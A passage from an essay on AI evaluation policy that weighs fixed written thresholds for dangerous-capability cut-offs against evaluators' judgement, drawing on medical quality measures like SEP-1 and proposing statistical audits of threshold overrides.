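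Whether judgement does better depends on how the judges err. Suppose the right place for a cyber cut-off is a 20 percent success rate on some test, but a panel mistakenly writes 35 percent. Every evaluator who follows the rule is 15 points too lenient. Without a rule, evaluators would each choose their own line, with a typical scatter of 10 points. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would then be:

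- with the mistaken rule: 15 points
- with evaluators who are right on average: 10 points
- with evaluators who lean 15 points towards leniency: √(15² + 10²) ≈ 18 points

Open judgement works better than the bad rule if the evaluators are impartial, but worse if they share a bias as large as the rule's. The German physicians had no stake in whether a patient had sepsis, but an evaluator whose employer wants to release a model has a stake in the result.

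Errors are also easier to find in a written rule than in expert opinion. Rhee and colleagues could test SEP-1 because Medicare had published its criteria, and the pneumonia audit worked because reviewers could check the charts for the same illness. If hospitals had reported only that their experts believed pneumonia was under control, reviewers would have had little to check. Outsiders have the same problem when a company says only that its staff considered the evidence and found a model acceptable.

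Evaluators can use both a written rule and their own judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a standard process that lets auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. A threshold could likewise have a written rule that evaluators may overrule if they record why. The fluid step in SEP-1 works this way, but the San Diego trial suggests that recording a reason can become a routine way to pass.

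Someone therefore has to count the exceptions. If evaluators overruled a threshold 20 times, 18 of them in favour of release, chance would be a poor explanation, because 20 flips of a fair coin give 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 tries. Either the definition is too broad or the evaluators lean towards release. An outside team could help find out which by judging the same 20 cases without seeing the original verdicts.
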